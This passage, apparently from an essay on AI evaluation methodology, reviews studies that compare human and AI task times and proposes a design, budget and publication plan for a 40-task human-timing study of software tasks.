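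A success on a benchmark isn't always an accepted result either. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests. If the 50% in the example were a test score and half of those successes were unusable, one AI attempt followed by a person would cost $93, and almost all of the saving would be gone. However, the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally do.

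The time it takes to check work, as a share of the time it takes to do it, varies widely. A METR maintainer's 3.5-minute review takes 70% as long as a five-minute fix. The share is 27% in GDPval and around 9% for METR's contractors, because they needed about an hour and a half to make the fixes themselves. If running the AI takes almost no time, using it saves time when its success rate is above the relevant percentage. A system with the same success rate for both can therefore save a newcomer time while slowing an insider down.

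An AI judge could cut the cost of checking if it were reliable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for digital jobs such as floor plans and 3D models. The judge opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The developers tuned it to match human judges on four earlier AI systems, whose combined acceptance rate was 3.3%, but it accepted far too much of the work of two newer models. GDPval's automatic grader did better. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves, but Patwardhan and colleagues still don't regard it as a full substitute for expert graders.

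### Computing power as the common budget

In machine learning research, waiting for experiments to run can take longer than thinking of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore compares how much computing power people and AI systems need to reach the same result through experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them eight new research tasks, each attempted by at least two people.

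The researcher, human or AI, only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI coding agent, the same one for everyone, writes and runs the code, so programming speed makes little difference. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on a single H100 graphics processor or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The 40 hours count only while the processor is busy, so a person can sleep or read between experiments without using them up, and an AI system can think for any length of time within the 120 hours.

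To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and check how much processor time each side needed to reach it. If a person's final score took 40 hours and an AI system reached the same score in 20, the system's compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored people, because it compared the model's average across runs with the best human attempt at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn had also paid the experts to spend four to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who works with an AI assistant.

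A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run by an expert. Nearly all of the difference is the expert's pay, since about 75 hours of work at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume comes to $9,000. They expect that AI systems would do even better with the same budget as the experts. A version of an older model, Opus 5.0, that had to think longer between experiments cost 53% more and was 38% more efficient, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

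Every attempt used one processor and ran one experiment after another, so the researcher could learn from each result before planning the next. Adding processors allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean a laboratory could manage with less than half the processors.

The apparent rate of progress also depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final score relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both figures come from the same runs, but they can differ this much because improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. Suppose a score rises by one point each time the processor time doubles. A model that finishes with 11 points instead of 10 has a score only 10% higher, but it reached 10 points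 in half the processor time, so its multiplier has doubled. The three-month figure therefore measures savings in processor time rather than improvement in the final score.

TasteVal also gives researchers a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. That drop probably overstates AI's disadvantage, because the experts had done the tasks only with scores and would presumably have struggled without them too.

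### Counting only active human hours

In METR's pilot of November 2026, people sped up a program with help from an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours and those with Claude Opus 4.6 took eight, which made the Fable 5 group 1.8 times as fast. These times count only active human time.

Active time leaves out the periods when the AI works alone. If someone spends 10 minutes writing instructions, leaves the agent to work for three hours and then reviews the result for 20 minutes, the task takes half an hour of active time but three and a half hours by the clock. The half hour matters most to an employer whose staff can do something else in the meantime, while the full three and a half hours matter more to a team waiting for the result. Neither figure includes the cost of computing power, so the 1.8 doesn't show which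 model is cheaper to use.

The design avoids two problems that damaged METR's follow-up productivity trial, because nobody has to work without AI and participants can't hold back tasks. But the pilot has no unaided group, so it can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

The 1.8 ratio also applies to one program and one target score. If the Fable 5 users found the easy improvements faster but not the hard ones, a lower target would have given a larger ratio. METR could repeat the pilot with each new model and multiply the ratios. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. But METR would need new participants every time, because anyone who has already sped up the program knows what works. It would also need a new task once people with AI could find nearly all the possible improvements in an hour or two.

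## What should a sound timing study do and report?

The main guide to comparing people with AI systems is *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025). They drew a checklist from research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which deals with whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and applied it to 115 published human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is "superhuman".

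*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, lists several common failings, citing the review. Samples are often too small to give a stable estimate. AI developers describe a model as "above human average" without explaining how expert the humans were. Recruitment can favour one kind of person, and evaluators sometimes save money by giving people a shorter or altered test.

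The checklist covers five stages. The last column below adds what each one means for a study that measures time.

| Stage | What Wei and colleagues ask for | In a timing study |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The same tasks for people and AI, instructions tried out beforehand, a justified sample size | Decide when the clock starts and stops |
| Recruitment | A defined population, a suitable way of sampling it, quality checks | Choose between insiders and newcomers |
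| Execution | Comparable instructions, tools and effort | Fix the pay, the time limit and the rule on using AI |
| Analysis | The same measures for both sides, with uncertainty ranges | Decide how failed attempts count |
| Documentation | A full account of the method, with data and materials | Publish every attempt, including the failures |

McCaslin and colleagues want a report to give, at a minimum, the time people were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the evaluators motivated people and how long a typical question took. A developer that reports no human baseline has to explain why.

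Developers were slow to report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard, and found many details given inconsistently and a few missing from all three. Benchmark papers have similar gaps. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one of the 101 mentioned a time limit.

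The conditions under which people are tested can change whether they outscore AI models. When Kang and colleagues showed people each image for 80 milliseconds, 13 of 20 models did better than the people. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only six models did. A reader given only the human score couldn't tell which conditions produced it.

### Guidance and criticism from 2026

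*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 guidelines for experiments that compare people with and without AI. It doesn't cover benchmarks, but much of its advice also applies to timing studies. Researchers should register their plan before collecting data, log active and idle time, report how many participants they excluded and why, and repeat the analysis with those participants included. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set of guidelines improves research.

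There is less agreement on whom to time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits tests of general mental abilities, but most of those adults would not finish an eight-hour programming task.

The essay *cyborg evals* argues that timing unaided engineers is now mostly impossible because nearly all of them depend on AI. It gives the illustration of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20. It proposes comparing people who use the current AI model with people who use the next one. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against judging AI mainly by what it can do alone. But assisted times shrink as AI improves, so evaluators who want a fixed yardstick still need to time unaided people and check whether those people have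 become slower.

### A design for 40 software tasks

An evaluator might want human completion times for 40 software tasks, each taking between 30 minutes and eight hours, to measure AI progress. The reference person would be a professional with at least three years' paid experience in the task's field who has never seen the codebase and works without AI. Applicants would all qualify through the same paid one-hour trial task, and would also report how often they had programmed without AI in the past year.

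The evaluator would choose ten tasks from each of four fields, such as web development, data processing, machine learning and security, and sort each field's tasks by estimated length into five bands of two. Five of the 40 tasks, one in each band, would be ones that METR timed before 2025. If people now took 2.5 times as long on these five, as in the essay's illustration, the difference would be clear, but a 20% slowdown would not be, because individual times vary too much.

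Before the timed attempts begin, someone who neither wrote nor reviewed the task would do it from scratch. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, independent experts did this for 96 tasks and found minor faults in 10% of them. At that rate, four of the 40 tasks would need repairs, and finding the faults only after timing began could waste up to 20 timed attempts.

The evaluator should then drop a task only if it is faulty, not because few people solve it. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of simple puzzles, had four people attempt each of 315 tasks and removed those that fewer than three solved. People got 91% right on the 136 tasks in the final benchmark, compared with 80% on all 315. This rule made sense for a benchmark meant to be easy for people, but in a timing study it would remove the tasks that take people longest.

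#### Who does which task

Each task gets five attempts, or 200 in all. Forty people, ten from each field, do five tasks each, one from every length band. Each field has two tasks in each band, and a random draw assigns one to five of the field's ten people and the other to the rest. Each person does their tasks in a random order, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same lengths.

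Because each person does one task in every band, a fast worker shortens one time in each. This prevents a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for in METR's data, where stronger people may have done the harder tasks. Two people in the same field share about two tasks on average, which lets a statistical model separate slow workers from long tasks. If about four of the five attempts at a task succeed, the estimate of its time is typically off by a factor of 1.5.

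#### Pay and time limits

Hourly pay rewards slow work, and a flat fee can punish it too heavily. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, paid $200 per finished task with a limit of five hours, so someone who needed the full five hours earned $40 an hour. A mixture of the two would work better:

- A correct answer earns $150 for each hour of the task's estimated length, however long it takes.
- Anyone still working at the time limit, which is four times the estimate, earns $100 per estimated hour instead.
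- In both cases, time beyond the estimate earns an extra $60 an hour.
- Stopping early or submitting a wrong answer earns only $60 for each hour worked.

For a task with an estimate of four hours, this gives:

| Result | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 2 hours | $600 | $300 |
| Correct after 4 hours | $600 | $150 |
| Correct after 8 hours | $840 | $105 |
| Stops after 1 hour | $60 | $60 |
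| Reaches the 16-hour limit | $1,120 | $70 |

Someone who could finish in four hours but stretches the work to eight gets only $60 for each extra hour, well below the $100 an hour METR has advertised. Giving up early pays badly and doesn't lead to an easier task, since everyone's five tasks are fixed. The scheme is weakest against a person who has no hope of succeeding but keeps the timer running until the limit. The evaluator would need activity logs to catch this.

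Screen recordings would help enforce the ban on AI. *ABC-Bench* used regular screenshots and compared people's submissions with answers from AI models.

#### Failed attempts

The evaluator should decide how to treat failures before anyone starts. Two reviewers who don't know how AI systems did on the task should use the recordings to put each failure into one of four groups: wrong answer, stopped early, reached the time limit, or outside cause. Only outside causes, such as a broken server or forbidden AI use, should remove an attempt from the analysis. The analysis should treat the rest as censored in a log-normal model. People who stop early should also estimate how much longer they would have needed, because the model assumes that quitting is unrelated to this remaining time.

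The evaluator would also publish the geometric mean of the successful times, for comparison with METR's figures. If nobody solves a task, the evaluator should report a lower limit on the completion time rather than an expert's guess. Tasks will probably go unsolved occasionally. If only 40% of people succeed on the longest tasks, about 8% of those tasks will have no success in five attempts.

#### Hours and cost

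The budget below assumes that three quarters of attempts succeed and that task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes the average length 2.7 hours. It also assumes that workers' times vary as much as those of METR's workers, by a factor of 2.3. Slow attempts then add more time than fast ones save, so the average attempt takes about a third longer than the task's median time.

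| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial task for 80 applicants, at $100 an hour | 80 | $8,000 |
| One pilot attempt per task, at $100 an hour | 140 | $14,000 |
| 200 timed attempts | 710 | $92,000 |
| Review of recordings, at $100 an hour | 100 | $10,000 |
| Reserve | – | $20,000 |
| Total | 1,030 | $144,000 |

The total leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, staff salaries and AI runs. It is close to the more than $150,000 that METR spent on human baselines for its 2025 study.

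The reserve covers the risk that the estimates are too low. Work on the financial models of Krumdick and colleagues overran its estimates by 46%, partly because the estimates were based on familiar work going smoothly. The same overrun here would add about 250 hours to the timed attempts but only $12,000 to their cost, since most of the extra time would be paid at $60 an hour.

### More tasks or more attempts?

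Timing more attempts at each task makes its time more accurate, while adding tasks makes an AI system's result depend less on which ones the evaluator chose. That dependence can be severe. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have moved the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20 hours.

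A simple formula for the error in an average over all the tasks shows how the two compare:

typical error (in logarithms) = √((d² + s²/k) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts on each, and s is the spread between workers, which is ln 2.3, or 0.83. The typical gap between a task's difficulty for AI and the difficulty expected from its human time is d. Based on the fit in the BRIDGE paper, a factor of four is a reasonable guess for this gap, so d is ln 4, or 1.39. More attempts per task reduce only the s² part, while more tasks reduce both parts.

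A new task costs more than another attempt, however. If a task costs $3,000 to write and pilot and a timed attempt costs $460, the options are:

| Plan | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 5 attempts each | $212,000 | 25% |
| 54 tasks, 2 attempts each | $212,000 | 23% |
| 61 tasks, 1 attempt each | $211,000 | 23% |
| 100 tasks, 2 attempts each | $392,000 | 16% |

On a fixed budget, cutting the attempts per task from five to two and spending the savings on more tasks barely improves precision. It would also leave more tasks without a time. Where 40% of people succeed, 36% of tasks would have no success in two attempts. With a single attempt per task, no two people would share a task, so the evaluator could not tell a slow worker from a long task. Five attempts are therefore worth paying for at these task lengths. If the evaluator could get good tasks almost free, for example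 from existing benchmarks, more tasks would be better than more attempts per task.

The balance also changes for very long tasks. Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, so five attempts would cost at least $40,000.

### Realism or clean timing?

Strict conditions make times easier to compare but can understate people's ability. Kang and colleagues fixed the size of every image on the screen. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, people got at most 61% right, even with unlimited viewing time and only two answers to choose from. The benchmark's published human score is 99%. The two tests used different questions, but Kang and colleagues think some details may have been too small to see without zooming. They recommend letting people zoom on such tasks or labelling the score as limited by the display.

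Programmers have their own equivalents of zooming, such as a familiar editor, a second monitor and web search. The 40-task study should allow all of these, because removing them would lengthen the times for reasons unrelated to the tasks. The evaluator should also let people spread a long task over several days, and should record both active hours and elapsed time. An untimed practice task would teach people how to submit an answer, so that learning to do so wouldn't add to their times on the short tasks.

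Automatic tests are a cheap and consistent way to score attempts, but they pass some code that no maintainer would accept. The evaluator could use them to decide when an attempt has succeeded, then have an experienced engineer judge whether the code is usable. The engineer shouldn't know whether a person or an AI system produced the code, just as the guidelines for randomised trials recommend that human graders not know whose work they are grading.

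### Openness or secrecy?

Other researchers can check a task's time properly only if they can see the task. But a public task may end up in an AI model's training data, and the model may then solve it from memory. Even publishing a description of the task can distort the results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, all on publicly known topics, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. The 40-task study would have about 20 tasks in that range, which reduces this risk only a little.

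Keeping tasks secret also has drawbacks. METR runs its private tasks only with companies that agree to keep none of the data, which can make it harder to test some models. Outsiders also have to trust that a secret task is fair.

A sensible compromise would be to publish ten tasks, two from each length band, and keep the other 30 private. For each private task, the evaluator would publish the times, field and length band, but not the topic. If later AI models do much better on the public tasks than on private ones of the same length, they were probably trained on the public ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers who can't publish sensitive details should show them to an independent body, which then vouches for the report. The same body could inspect the 30 private tasks.

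### What to publish

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, concludes that more benchmarks need to report human times if measurements like METR's are to spread to other fields. An average time for each task omits the number of attempts, the failures and who did the work, so the evaluator should publish one row for every attempt, including those left out of the main analysis.

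| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Active time, breaks, and start and end dates | Use a different definition of human time |
| Outcome, score and reason for any failure | Count failures in another way |
| An anonymous identifier for each worker, the same across all tasks | Separate fast workers from short tasks |
| The worker's field, range of experience, trial result and recent use of AI | Check who the reference person really was |
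| The order of tasks and how the evaluator assigned them | Test for practice effects and uneven assignment |
| The estimate made beforehand, the time limit and the pay terms | Measure the error in estimates and the effect of incentives |
| The version of the task and the score needed to pass | Make sure that people and AI systems did the same task |

A study should publish its registered plan, any departures from it, the instructions and the analysis code along with the data. It should also publish the AI results for each run, as METR does for both versions of its time-horizon suite. Outside researchers have made good use of these results. Zhao, for example, grouped the runs into batches by start time, because runs from the same batch may share a fault and so provide less independent evidence than runs from different batches.

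Estimated and measured times need to cover the same tasks to be comparable. *APEX-Agents* reports that its experts overestimated times by 33%, but this compares the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours, with the average measured time for the 96 tasks that people redid, 1.37 hours. The average estimate for those 96 tasks was 1.70 hours, so the overestimate was 24%. Readers with the data for each task could make this correction without relying on the published averages.

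Even without names, an exact job history could identify one of the 40 specialists within a small professional network. The evaluator should therefore publish experience in broad ranges and share the screen recordings only with researchers who sign an agreement. The specialists would need to consent to both before their first task, because anyone who refused afterwards would leave a gap in the data.
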